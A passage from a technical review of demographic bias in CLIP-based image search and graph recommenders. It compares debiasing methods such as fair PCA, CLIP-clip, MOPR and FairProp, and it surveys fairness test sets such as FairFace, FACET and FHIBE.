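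They also tested the models on data in which all items appear equally often, so favouring popular items gives no advantage. LightGCN and matrix factorisation were almost equally accurate (0.0117 and 0.0116 on Douban, 0.0446 and 0.0438 on Gowalla). These results measure accuracy rather than exposure, and the models may have used different training objectives. Still, if the graph were the main cause of the problem, LightGCN should have done clearly worse.

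More recently, Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026) agree with Chen and colleagues on the cause but not on the role of depth. In *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, they argue that dividing by the numbers of links, as LightGCN does, can't by itself stop popular items from scoring highly. They found that more popular items generally had a higher cosine similarity to the users who had interacted with them. So correcting for the length of the vectors in a trained recommender isn't enough, because their directions have moved too.

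Islam and colleagues give deeper layers more weight in their own method, reasoning that distant neighbours include more unpopular items. This seems to contradict the finding that extra layers push such items out. But the method also reduces the weight of links that probably reflect popularity, so depth may help once something else limits the influence of popularity. Islam and colleagues also judge the method by its accuracy on data with random or nearly complete exposure, not by the share of unpopular items.

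They also generated training data with different degrees of popularity skew. When the skew was mild, plain LightGCN was often more accurate than most of the corrections they tested, so an operator should measure the skew before trying to remove it.

Little of this applies directly to search with a frozen encoder, because the d^(3/2) pull and the learned popularity pattern both come from training on clicks, and averaging frozen vectors involves no training. Both effects become relevant when an operator trains a recommender on top of the encoder.

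### From popular items to groups of people

None of these studies recorded who appears in the items, but the Douban figures can illustrate how much a recommender might amplify a skew. If clicks and recommendations were as concentrated on popular items as they are on Douban, and men appeared in half of all pictures but 70% of the most popular fifth, men would appear in about 67% of the clicked pictures and 70% of the recommended ones. Most of this skew comes from the clicks. The recommender adds only about three points, even though it rarely recommends anything from the other four fifths of the catalogue.

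Recommendations are much more skewed if the few most popular items are more skewed than the rest. If men appear in 90% of the most popular 0.6% of items, and still in 70% of the top fifth as a whole, they appear in about 82% of the recommendations. An operator checking whether popularity causes a demographic skew should therefore look first at the few items that fill most of the slots.

If popular and unpopular items show the same mix of people, amplifying the popular ones doesn't change each group's share of exposure. In *Beyond-Accuracy*, a review of 21 publications on graph recommenders, Duricic, Kowald and colleagues (2023) suggest that more diverse recommendations can promote fairness because they spread exposure over more items. This is fairer to items, but it is fairer to groups of people only if the popular items are more skewed than the others.

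### When does a minority reach the top ranks?

The examples so far assume a link between group and popularity. Research on social networks explains how that link can arise. In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) modelled a network that grows by one person at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing members. The chance of linking to a given member is proportional to that member's number of links times the newcomer's preference for the member's group, which is w for the newcomer's own group and 1 − w for the other.

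The paper calls this preference h, but it differs from the share of links that connect members of the same group. At w = 0.5, newcomers ignore group, so in a network with a 20% minority, only about a fifth of a minority member's links go to other minority members.

Solving the paper's equations for a minority of 20% in a large network gives these shares:

| Preference w in both groups | Minority's share of all link ends | Share of the top 10% by links | Share of the top 1% |
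|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the other group) | 50% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 57% | 94% |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 (only the same group) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The minority gains when people prefer the other group, because the four out of five newcomers who belong to the majority then seek links with the few minority members. At w = 0.8 the minority loses, because most newcomers belong to the majority and prefer to link to their own group, and popular majority members also attract some minority newcomers. At w = 1 the network splits in two, and members compete for links only within their own group. The minority's loss is small across all links but severe among the most-linked members, from whom a ranked list draws its results.

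Karimi and colleagues found the same pattern in four real networks. In a network of sexual contacts and a dating network, most links ran between groups, and minorities were over-represented among the best-connected people. In a network of scientific co-authors, 23% of members were women, the preference for the same gender was mild (about 0.57), and women were slightly under-represented among the best-connected. In a citation network with two fields of physics that rarely cited each other, the smaller field was strongly under-represented among the best-connected papers.

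Counting links is the simplest way to rank by position. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested PageRank, which gives a high score to pages that other high-scoring pages link to, and Who-to-Follow, Twitter's method for recommending accounts. For their paper, *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, they generated networks of 2,000 nodes with links that have a direction, like those between web pages, and switched the two tendencies on and off separately.

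When links depended only on popularity, PageRank scores were unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 (0 means all scores are equal). But the minority's share of the top ranks stayed, on average, within five percentage points of its share of the network. The top ranks became skewed by group when links also depended on group membership. Popularity alone therefore makes scores unequal without favouring a group, just as the link bonus does when both groups have the same number of well-linked pictures.

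The majority's preference mattered most for group skew, accounting for 61% of the explanatory importance in a statistical model of the PageRank results, compared with 31% for the minority's preference and 8% for the minority's size. Minorities were often under-represented when the majority preferred its own group and over-represented when the majority preferred the minority. Showing more results rarely helped, because a group under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so until the list covered about 80% of the network.

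One of their real networks, used to study gender, consists of the Wikipedia pages of 3,159 US politicians and the links between them. Women make up 15% of the politicians, but their pages receive only about 11% of the links, according to the paper's link counts. Both groups have a mild preference for their own gender, about 0.6, and the model that combines popularity with this preference fits the network best. The ranked nodes are pages about politicians, not photographs or the people who made them, so this does not directly test image recommendations.

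Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that a minority can improve its position by linking more within its own group if the majority does the same. Karimi and colleagues' equations also show this effect. With the majority's preference for its own group fixed at 0.8, the minority's share of link ends rises from 13% to 23% as its own preference goes from 0.5 to 1. *Stronger together?* (2024), however, describes a "homophily trap", in which more linking within a minority reduces its members' opportunities. A likely reason for the disagreement is that newcomers in Karimi and colleagues' model always make the same number of links. At a real social gathering, people who talk only to members of a small group may meet fewer people.

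In a shop, the comparable preference is the customers'. Advice to minorities has no direct equivalent, because photographs can't choose their links. If customers who buy a product shown on a male model mostly buy others shown on male models, and such products are the majority, the same process could leave pictures of women with fewer links. But shops also promote products and remove old ones, which these network models leave out.

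### Do items without a picture or text lose visibility?

*Generating with Fairness* measures visibility bias, the disadvantage of items with missing content, by comparing these items' share of the top K recommendations, P_r, with their share of the catalogue, P_d:

F@K = 1 − |P_r − P_d| / P_d

A value of 1 means incomplete items get exactly their share of exposure. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, too much exposure lowers the score just as too little does.

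The experiment used three datasets, including one of Amazon baby products with a picture and a text for each item. The team randomly deleted 40% of these pictures and texts but left every item with at least one, so 80% of the items were incomplete. LightGCN, the baseline, which uses no content, had an F@10 of 87%, while most recommenders that use content scored between 84% and 86%. If incomplete items were under-exposed, they filled about 70% of the recommendation slots with LightGCN and 67 to 69% with most of the content-based recommenders.

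For most methods, the measured bias is only one to three percentage points of exposure, which is smaller than the variation in LightGCN's score (a standard deviation of 6.4 points over repeated runs). LightGCN has no information about which items are incomplete, so its distance from 100% must have another cause. Popularity is a plausible one, because if a few items fill most of the recommendation slots, the score depends heavily on which of them happened to lose their picture or text.

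Two methods designed for incomplete data, LRMM and MILK, did far worse. They scored 70% and 57%, which would give incomplete items about 56% and 46% of the slots instead of 80%. Visibility bias can therefore be large, but it depends on how a recommender handles missing content. In real shops, content isn't missing at random, and items that lack a picture may also have fewer clicks. Both could make such items less likely to be recommended, so an audit would have to compare items of similar popularity to separate the two effects.

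## What reduces the skew without retraining the encoder?

An operator can correct a skew in the embeddings, the query, the list of results or the links between items. These corrections differ in how much they reduce accuracy and in whether the operator has to know who is in each picture.

### Taking gender out of the embeddings

After auditing CLIP, Wang and colleagues proposed one of the first corrections for its skew, CLIP-clip, which involves no training. The method needs a set of pictures with gender labels. For each dimension of the image vectors, it estimates the mutual information between the values in that dimension and the labels, which is zero if the values give no information about gender. It then deletes the highest-scoring dimensions from both the image and the text vectors, and the system ranks by the cosine similarity of what is left. Wang and colleagues deleted 100 dimensions.

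The weakness of deleting dimensions is that encoders don't necessarily represent gender in a few separate dimensions. If gender were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, deleting 112 of them would remove 22% of the gender information and 22% of everything else.

Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, compared CLIP-clip with fair PCA, which removes directions instead of dimensions. Fair PCA projects the vectors so that no linear function of the result correlates with the group label. For two groups, this is true exactly when both have the same mean vector, and the smallest projection that achieves it removes a single direction:

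x* = x − (x · d) d / ‖d‖²

Here d is the difference between the mean vectors for pictures of men and pictures of women. An image's dot product with a query is linear in the image vector, so after the projection both groups have the same mean score for every query. For seven racial groups, the method has to remove at most six directions.

The difference in cost is large. Ali and colleagues corrected CLIP ViT-B/16 for gender and measured its accuracy (in percent) on four recognition tests that have little to do with gender:

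| Test | CLIP | CLIP-clip, 400 of 512 dimensions left | CLIP-clip, 256 left | Learned prefix | Fair PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.8 | 55.4 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 65.6 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Food-101 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 76.6 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| VOC objects | 85.7 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 82.9 | 85.6 |

In image search, fair PCA reduced the disparities for both gender and race, while CLIP-clip did well mainly for gender. Neither method depends on human labels. When Ali and colleagues used CLIP's gender predictions for the people in the training pictures, ImageNet accuracies stayed within about a point of those in the table.

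Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal shares of the results. Fair PCA equalises the means over the whole labelled sample, so pictures of male pilots could still score higher than pictures of female pilots. A group whose scores vary more would also take more of the top places. Changing the vectors also can't add pictures of women to a collection that has few, which is why Kong and colleagues still found about 70 men in the top 100 after applying CLIP-clip.

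### Learned prefixes and other corrections to the query vector

Berg and colleagues (2022) leave the image vectors unchanged and add a prefix of a few trained vectors before the words of the query. During training, a classifier predicts the gender of the people in the pictures from the pictures' similarities to the query, and the prefix is adjusted until the classifier fails. A second objective keeps captions matched to their pictures. DebiasCLIP, which uses this method, had the least gender skew and the most racial skew of the models in Hamidieh and colleagues' audit.

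Ali and colleagues found that the published prefix did not reduce the disparity on Flickr30K. They suspect its training gave too much weight to keeping the matches and too little to removing bias, but Berg and colleagues didn't publish the weight they used.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* compares the prefix with four newer methods on about 11,000 FairFace portraits. The table gives MaxSkew@1000 for gender, with equal shares as the target, averaged over the queries of each type:

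| Method | What it corrects | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP ViT-B/16) | – | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 |
| Learned prefix | Query | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 |
| Projection | Query vector | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| Bend-VLM | Vectors, separately for each input | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| SANER | Vectors of neutral queries only | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DebiasLens | Text encoder's output | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
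| DebiasLens | Image encoder's output | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 |

A score of 0.335 means the larger gender group makes up about 70% of the results, and 0.102 means about 55%. The lowest scores are close to the best a fair ranking could achieve here. A ranking that ignored gender would score about 0.06 if the portraits have the same mix as FairFace as a whole, which is 53% male.

The projection method removes gender directions from the query vector by formula, without using any pictures. It made the results for occupations worse, and on a separate set of 25 stereotype queries it raised the skew from 0.338 to 0.520, which means the larger group made up about 84% of the results. This may be because the direction that separates "man" from "woman" in text differs from the one that separates pictures of men and women.

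### Finding the bias inside the encoder

DebiasLens, the new method in that comparison, tries to isolate gender in features that people can interpret. It works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output for faces or captions. This network rewrites each vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Its training needs no group labels.
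2. Use labelled examples to find features that are active for at least 90% of one group but not for the other groups. Keep the most active one for each group.
3. Set those features to zero and reconstruct the vector.
4. Mix 60% of the reconstruction with 40% of the original.

The team's control experiment undermines the explanation for gender in the image encoder. With a mix of 60%, skew was 0.139 after switching off the gender features and 0.141 after switching off randomly chosen ones, so nearly all of the improvement must come from replacing the vectors with imperfect reconstructions. Switching off the race or age features reduced skew more than switching off random ones. With none of the original vector mixed back in, switching off the race features reduced racial skew to 0.435, compared with 0.576 for random features. In the text encoder, switching off the gender features affected only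 gender bias.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for gender bias in an OpenCLIP model's 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of a picture. They compared each head's output for pictures of a profession with text vectors for that profession and for words such as "woman" or "he", and flagged heads whose output pointed clearly towards one gender. They then replaced the flagged heads' output with its average over all pictures and used the model to sort 25,416 photographs into 42 professions.

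The model originally labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Averaging out four heads reduced the overall association between gender and errors by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362 on Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.42%. Averaging out random heads from the same layers didn't have this effect, so the four heads carry gender information. Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds for flagging heads on the same photographs they used to test the change, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

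The effects were weaker and less consistent for age. Yasser and colleagues present the method as a diagnosis rather than a correction, because switching off a head that leans towards one group can push predictions towards another. They didn't test it on search, where an operator would have to re-encode the whole collection after altering the encoder.

### What happens when the correction is too strong?

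A search engine that returned random pictures from a balanced collection would have almost no skew. Any method that damages the vectors enough will therefore look fair, so a skew score means little without a measure of accuracy.

DebiasLens shows this clearly, because one setting controls its strength. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, and the gender skew for adjectives:

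| Share of the reconstruction in the mix | Accuracy, image encoder corrected | Skew | Accuracy, text encoder corrected | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 0.188 | 99.1% | 0.167 |
| 60% | 97.5% | 0.142 | 98.5% | 0.071 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 0.117 | 96.3% | 0.092 |
| 100% | 59.1% | 0.106 | 87.8% | 0.132 |

Raising the reconstruction's share of the mix from 60% to 100% in the image encoder reduces the skew by less than 0.04 and lowers accuracy by 38 points. In the text encoder, the skew rises again over the same range. The top row is puzzling because a mix with no reconstruction is the original vector and should have CLIP's own skew of 0.219. Part of the improvement seems to come from something other than the switched-off features.

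Ali and colleagues saw the same problem with CLIP-clip. Deleting many dimensions still left enough information to find pictures of professions, but a query such as "a funny person" could return what looked like random faces.

Retrieval depends on the alignment that training created between image and text vectors, and a correction that changes the image vectors without regard to the text can break it. *FairCLIP* (Wang, Zhang and Sang, 2022) tries to avoid this by using both. It first trains a text vector for each of several visible attributes, including gender, age, glasses and grey hair, and then trains a square matrix that multiplies every stored image vector. The matrix is trained to make men's and women's pictures equally similar to the gender vectors, while making attributes such as glasses more prominent.

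They tested this on three sets of faces with twelve words such as "smart" and "poor". On one set, uncorrected CLIP returned 89 men in the top 100 for "a photo of a smart person". The matrix reduced the average bias for gender and age by 35%. It made retrieval of ordinary photographs moderately worse. On Flickr30K, the right picture came first for 66.2% of captions, down from 68.2%, compared with only 62.8% for CLIP-clip.

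Even a correction that preserves alignment worsens results for queries that name a gender. Suppose 70% of the pictures of drivers in a collection show men. If the vectors contain no gender information, "a woman driving" gets the same ranking as "a person driving", and about 70% of the results are wrong. Removing only part of the gender information reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

With a projection such as fair PCA, an operator can avoid this by correcting the query alone. If P is the projection, then

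(Pc) · v = (Pc) · (Pv)

so the dot products are the same whether or not the stored image vectors go through the projection. (With cosine similarity there is a slight difference, because the lengths of the image vectors change.) The operator can leave the index as it is, project the vectors of neutral queries, and use the original vector for "a woman driving". SANER follows the same principle by correcting only texts that mention no group. The system then has to recognise which queries name a gender, and this is easy for "woman" but harder for "ballerina" or the name of an athlete.

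### Searching once for each group

The simplest correction in Ali and colleagues' comparison adds gender or race to the query and leaves the vectors and the encoder unchanged. To find ten pictures of doctors, the system searches once for female doctors and once for male doctors, then returns the top five of each. For race, it runs one search per group.

This method did very well on every fairness measure applied to search. It clearly beat the learned prefix on gender and CLIP-clip on race, although both need labelled pictures. It uses the encoder's knowledge of gender instead of trying to erase it.

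Ali and colleagues point out that the good scores depend partly on the test sets, in which the groups are roughly balanced. One of their measures rewards equal shares, and another compares each group's share of the results with its share of the remaining pictures. In a collection that is 80% male, a list that is half women would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The method also can't correct embeddings for uses that have no text to change, such as "more like this" recommendations.

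The comparison doesn't measure two practical problems. The number of searches grows quickly, since two genders and seven racial groups make 14 combinations, more than the ten results on a typical first page. Adding "female" to a query may also favour pictures in which gender is especially prominent, so a search for "female construction worker" could bring up more of the sexualised caricatures that Kay and colleagues found.

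### Balancing the list of results

Kong and colleagues correct the results after an ordinary search. Their method, post-hoc bias mitigation (PBM), predicts the gender of the person in each picture and picks high-ranking pictures from each group in equal numbers. The predictions can come from a separate classifier or from CLIP itself, which compares each picture with a text for each gender. For the 45 occupations on which CLIP-clip left a normalised difference of about 0.4, PBM brought the difference close to zero in most lists.

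That score is partly built in, because the method enforces the quantity that the score measures. The remaining skew depends on the classifier's errors. If 80% of the best-matching pictures show men and the classifier mislabels 5% of each group, about 17% of the pictures labeled as women actually show men, and a list split evenly by label contains only 42% women.

Balancing can also bring in pictures from far down the ranking. If one in ten relevant pictures shows a woman, a list of 100 with 50 women has to include pictures from around rank 500. Whether those are still good matches depends on the collection. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024) describes how an operator can weaken the correction by making the balanced choice only some of the time.

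### Why can a balanced list still leave out Black women?

A list of 100 people could contain 50 White women and 50 Black men. Checking gender and race separately would show perfect balance, even though the list contains no Black women.

Oesterling and colleagues propose a measure that can, multi-group proportional representation (MPR). It starts from a set C of statistics, each of which assigns a number to every picture, for example +1 if it shows a Black woman and −1 if it doesn't. For a list of k results and a reference population Q,

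MPR = the largest value, over all c in C, of | mean of c over the k results − mean of c over Q |

In the example, suppose the four combinations of gender and race are equally common in the reference population. MPR is 0 if C contains only gender and race. It rises to 0.5 if C also contains the statistic for Black women, because the mean of that statistic is −1 in the list and −0.5 in the population.

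Their algorithm, MOPR, builds a list that keeps MPR below a chosen limit:

1. Choose the k pictures with the highest total similarity to the query.
2. Find the statistic in C on which this list differs most from the reference population.
3. If the difference exceeds the limit, add a constraint on that statistic and choose again.
4. Repeat until no statistic exceeds the limit.

The algorithm doesn't have to count every possible group, which matters because the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of results. To keep each step fast, it allows fractions of pictures and rounds them at the end, but the rounding can fail when the limit is very strict.

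Oesterling and colleagues tested it on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with ten occupation queries and 50 results each. They compared it with plain CLIP search and with MMR, a standard method that picks pictures similar to the query but different from those already chosen. With ten groups (two genders and five racial categories), equal shares would be 10% each:

| Method | All women | Black women | Asian women | Indian women | White men |
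|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 32.2% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| MMR | 35.4% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 28.8% |
| MOPR | 50.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.8% |

MMR increased the share of White men, so making the pictures look more varied does not necessarily make the people in them more varied. MOPR came much closer to equal shares, and it gave the best combination of similarity and representation on all three face datasets in the study.

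The constraints in this test appear to have covered gender and race only separately. Men make up exactly 50% of MOPR's results for every query, and the racial groups 20% each, but the combinations range from 7% for Asian women to 13% for Asian men. This is a mild form of the problem that MOPR addresses. To constrain the combinations, C has to include them, for instance through decision trees that split by gender and then by race.

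The choice of reference population can also reintroduce the encoder's bias. In the tests that aimed for proportional rather than equal shares, Oesterling and colleagues used FairFace, which is balanced by design, as the reference. But for each query they kept only the 10,000 pictures that CLIP ranked highest. With a standardised gap of 0.5 in men's favour, about 70% of those pictures would show men, and the algorithm would treat that share as its target. Two of the datasets also lacked labels for race and age, so the team predicted them from CLIP's vectors.

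### Balancing the neighbours in a graph

The remaining corrections come from the literature on graphs. They address the skew that neighbour averaging adds when items link mostly to others of the same group. Lin and colleagues designed BeMap to give every node a balanced set of neighbours. It works as follows:

1. For each node, count the members of each group within two links and compute a balance score, 1 / (difference between the counts + 1).
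2. In every round of training, choose neighbours at random so that the node and its chosen neighbours contain equal numbers from both groups. Neighbours with a higher balance score have a better chance.
3. If all the neighbours belong to the node's own group, balance is impossible. Keep only a quarter of them, but at least four, to weaken the effect of averaging.
4. Average over the chosen neighbours and update the network's weights.

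Balancing the neighbours removes links. If a picture of a man has ten neighbours, eight showing men and two showing women, it would keep only three of them, one showing a man and two showing women. The average then includes less information about the content of related items.

Kariotakis and Konar keep all the links in FairProp and correct the vectors instead. After every round of averaging, the program moves each node's vector by the difference between the overall mean and the mean of the node's group:

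h* = h + (mean of all nodes) − (mean of the node's group)

FairProp gives all groups the same mean vector, as fair PCA does. It shifts every vector in a group by the same amount, so it needs a group label for every node, whereas fair PCA removes the same direction from all vectors regardless of group. A single correction at the end would also equalise the means, but Kariotakis and Konar show in a simplified case that this reduces accuracy mostly for the minority group. FairProp corrects the vectors in every round so that the averaging can smooth out the change.

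Both teams tested their methods on classification. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points, and each row compares a method with the same kind of network without it:

| Method | Data | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeMap | Pokec-z (social network) | 70.6% → 68.9% | 8.9 → 0.7 |
| BeMap | NBA players | 72.2% → 67.8% | 4.0 → 3.9 |
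| FairProp | Pokec-z | 67.6% → 67.2% | 5.2 → 0.7 |
| FairProp | Pokec-n (social network) | 67.7% → 67.3% | 6.6 → 0.2 |
| FairProp | Credit | 80.9% → 80.8% | 3.5 → 0.4 |
| FairProp | Recidivism | 67.1% → 66.8% | 18.4 → 3.5 |

On the NBA data, BeMap reduced the gap in equal opportunity from 13.1 to 4.1, but it left the parity gap unchanged and lowered accuracy by more than four points. The balance scores seem to matter, since other ways of sampling neighbours left a parity gap of 5.0 or more on Pokec-z.

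FairProp reduces performance less, but the reduction is measured against the network it builds on. That network scored 67.1% on Recidivism, while Lin and colleagues got 85.9% from an ordinary graph network, possibly because the teams prepared the data differently. When predicting a number instead of a class, FairProp eliminated the gap in average predictions, but on German Credit, one of three datasets, the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481.

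### Does rewiring the links work?

Another approach changes the graph before or during training. EDITS alters links and features until the groups' vectors have similar distributions, and FairDrop removes more links within groups than between them. Lin and colleagues compared both with an ordinary graph network and found mixed results. On Recidivism, the parity gap fell from 8.5 to 7.6 with EDITS and to 6.8 with FairDrop, and on Credit it fell from 17.9 to 13.3 and 14.2, respectively. But on Pokec-z it rose from 8.9 to 10.4 with EDITS and to 9.5 with FairDrop, and on the NBA data it rose from 4.0 to 18.2 with EDITS.

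The results were mostly better for predicting missing links, a task closer to recommendation. Kariotakis and Konar measured the difference between the average predicted probability of links within groups and that of links between groups. On the Cora citation network, this difference was 0.031 for an uncorrected model, 0.022 with FairDrop, 0.009 with EDITS and 0.003 with FairProp. FairWire, which discourages such differences during training, reduced it to zero, but its AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.908 for the uncorrected model.

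None of these main experiments used features from a frozen image-text encoder, and none counted the people in search results. BeMap's sampling and FairProp's shift don't depend on training, so an operator could apply either to stored CLIP vectors. Both would equalise the groups' mean scores only across the whole collection. FairProp's shift could also change how pictures score on things other than gender. If pictures of men show sport more often than pictures of women do, the difference between the group means partly reflects sport as well as gender, so the shift would move every picture of a man slightly away from sport, including pictures of footballers.

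### What does each correction need?

| Correction | Group labels | Target share for the results | What the operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-clip | A labelled sample, once | No | Stored vectors and query vectors |
| Fair PCA | A labelled sample, once | No | Query vectors, or both kinds |
| Learned prefix | A labelled sample, for training | No | The text encoder's input |
| DebiasLens | A labelled sample, to choose features | No | The encoder's internal output |
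| One search per group | None | Yes | The query text |
| PBM | A prediction for each candidate | Yes, equal shares | The list of results |
| MOPR | Labels or predictions for each candidate | Yes, a reference population | The list of results |
| BeMap | A label for every linked item | No | The links used in averaging |
| FairProp | A label for every item | No | The averaged vectors |

Correcting the vectors doesn't require the operator to choose a target, but the results then follow the mix of people in the relevant pictures. Correcting the list can meet any target, but the operator has to decide which share is fair, which is disputed. The operator also has to guess the gender or race of each person pictured, which some may be unwilling or legally unable to do. Searching once per group avoids storing such guesses, although they are still implicit in the encoder's output.

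Of these methods, an operator who can only send text to somebody else's search engine can use just the group-specific searches, because the others need access to vectors, scores or labels.

### Do the published improvements hold up?

The results for CLIP-clip vary between studies. Ali and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both found that it weakens the link between gender and scores. But Wang, Zhang and Sang found that it increased gender bias by 46% on FairFace and 34% on UTKFace, and reduced it only on CelebA, and then only slightly. They used a different version of CLIP, and the effect of deleting dimensions may well depend on how the encoder spreads gender across them. The learned prefix was easier to reproduce. On FairFace, the DebiasLens team measured a skew of 0.119 for adjectives, close to the 0.123 published earlier.

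The clearest failure concerns a different method, also called FairCLIP, that Luo and colleagues published in 2024 for medical images. It is unrelated to Wang, Zhang and Sang's matrix. It fine-tunes CLIP, so it isn't a correction for a frozen encoder. An extra term in the training objective penalises differences between groups in how similar the images are to their own texts.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated FairCLIP's glaucoma detection experiments on 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes. They found that the published code computed the similarities differently from the paper and chose the best model using the test data. With both the original code and a version that matched the paper, the extra term made the groups' similarities more alike, as intended, but improved neither fairness nor accuracy. A further test on FairFace didn't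 support the original claim either.

One possible reason is that the method equalises the wrong quantity. The extra term concerns a scan's similarity to its own clinical note, but a diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "glaucoma" or to "non-glaucoma". Bakker and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but search has the same problem, since equal mean similarities don't ensure equal shares of the results.

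Weak baselines are a wider problem. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used seven datasets to test about a dozen methods for training fairer image classifiers. They compared each method with a carefully tuned ordinary classifier and checked whether the method narrowed the gap between groups without making any group worse off. Most did not clearly beat the tuned classifier. The choice of optimiser and learning rate affected fairness more than model depth or batch size did, so a method can appear to work because its developers tuned it better than the baseline. The exception was combining several kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), which consistently improved fairness without reducing accuracy.

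Tan and colleagues didn't test image search, and a frozen encoder has no learning rate to tune. The comparable baseline for search is to run one query per group, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", which takes almost no setup. The published comparisons for DebiasLens and MOPR both leave out this baseline, so we don't know whether either method does better.

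## Which fairness checks exist, and how far can they be trusted?

Every comparison of encoders or corrections depends on a test set, a fixed collection of pictures with labels for the people in them. The same encoder can get quite different scores on two test sets, because the pictures differ and were labelled by different people in different ways.

### Six test sets

Most audits of search results use FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of its faces from Flickr. To keep White faces from dominating, they labelled a first random sample, used it to estimate the demographic mix of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged the race, gender and age of each face, and the team kept a label if at least two agreed. The team then trained a model on these labels and rechecked the faces where the model and the workers disagreed.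 This catches careless errors, but not errors the model learned from the workers.

Kärkkäinen and Joo used only pictures whose Creative Commons licences allow reuse. The photograph's owner grants such a licence, and the person pictured may never have consented. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, write that many developers wrongly assume these licences resolve privacy concerns.

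FairFace is useful for finding associations because a close-up of a face gives an encoder little reason to rank one adult above another for "doctor". *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses it for healthcare occupations and merges its age groups into three, the youngest covering ages 0 to 19. Auditors should exclude children before testing occupations by age, because an encoder should rank a 12-year-old low for "surgeon".

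The Chicago Face Database removes more of the context by using uniform clothes and backgrounds. According to Xiang and colleagues, the people in it consented and reported their own demographic details, but the database's creators don't explain how they obtained consent.

PHASE, from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), has whole scenes with captions. It labels 35,347 people in 18,889 pictures from Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with alt text. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each person, and for age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity they saw only the cropped person, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of people, but on ethnicity for only 51% and on a six-step scale of skin tone for 27%. Nobody asked the people in the pictures, because Garcia and colleagues say that is impossible with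 a dataset of this kind.

The captions make PHASE suitable for measuring unequal accuracy. CLIP ranked the right caption in its top ten for 74.0% of the pictures of babies and children but only 55.9% of those of adults, a difference far too large to be chance. The results for ethnicity are much weaker. The Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian groups have only 16 pictures each, so their top-five rates of 62.5% and 37.5% represent ten and six pictures. Garcia and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results for ethnicity partly to subjective labels, but groups this small would give inconsistent results even with perfect labels.

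Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) introduced the PATA dataset in *DeAR* because a cropped face shows nothing that would make a caption right or wrong. They crawled 4,934 pictures from the web, sorted them into 24 scenes, and labelled them for gender, five racial groups and two age groups. Each scene has offensive captions and flattering ones, such as "photo of a law-abiding citizen".

For flattering captions, CLIP's MaxSkew for gender was 0.13 on PATA and 0.29 on FairFace. This difference doesn't show that context reduces bias, because Seth and colleagues used the top 100 results on PATA and the top 1,000 on FairFace. A PATA scene has only 100 to 400 pictures. If they ranked each scene separately, as the design suggests, the top 100 included at least a quarter of the scene's pictures and sometimes nearly all of them. Results that include nearly all of a scene's pictures must have nearly the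 same gender mix as the scene, so their skew will be low even if the model is biased.

Meta's *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a search for people at work. It contains 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people in 52 classes, such as nurse, gardener and guitarist. Trained annotators from six countries labelled perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone, with three labelling each person's skin tone. CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked female, and nurses 12.9 points more often. It recognised gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked male. Only 21% of the people were labelled as having stereotypically female attributes, compared with 67% for stereotypically male ones. Xiang and colleagues class FACET as a dataset without consent.

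Sony's FHIBE, which Xiang and colleagues released in 2025, is the exception in that the people pictured gave informed consent. They also received payment, reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, and can withdraw at any time and keep the money. The dataset contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives its purpose as evaluating fairness and robustness across people, cameras and surroundings.

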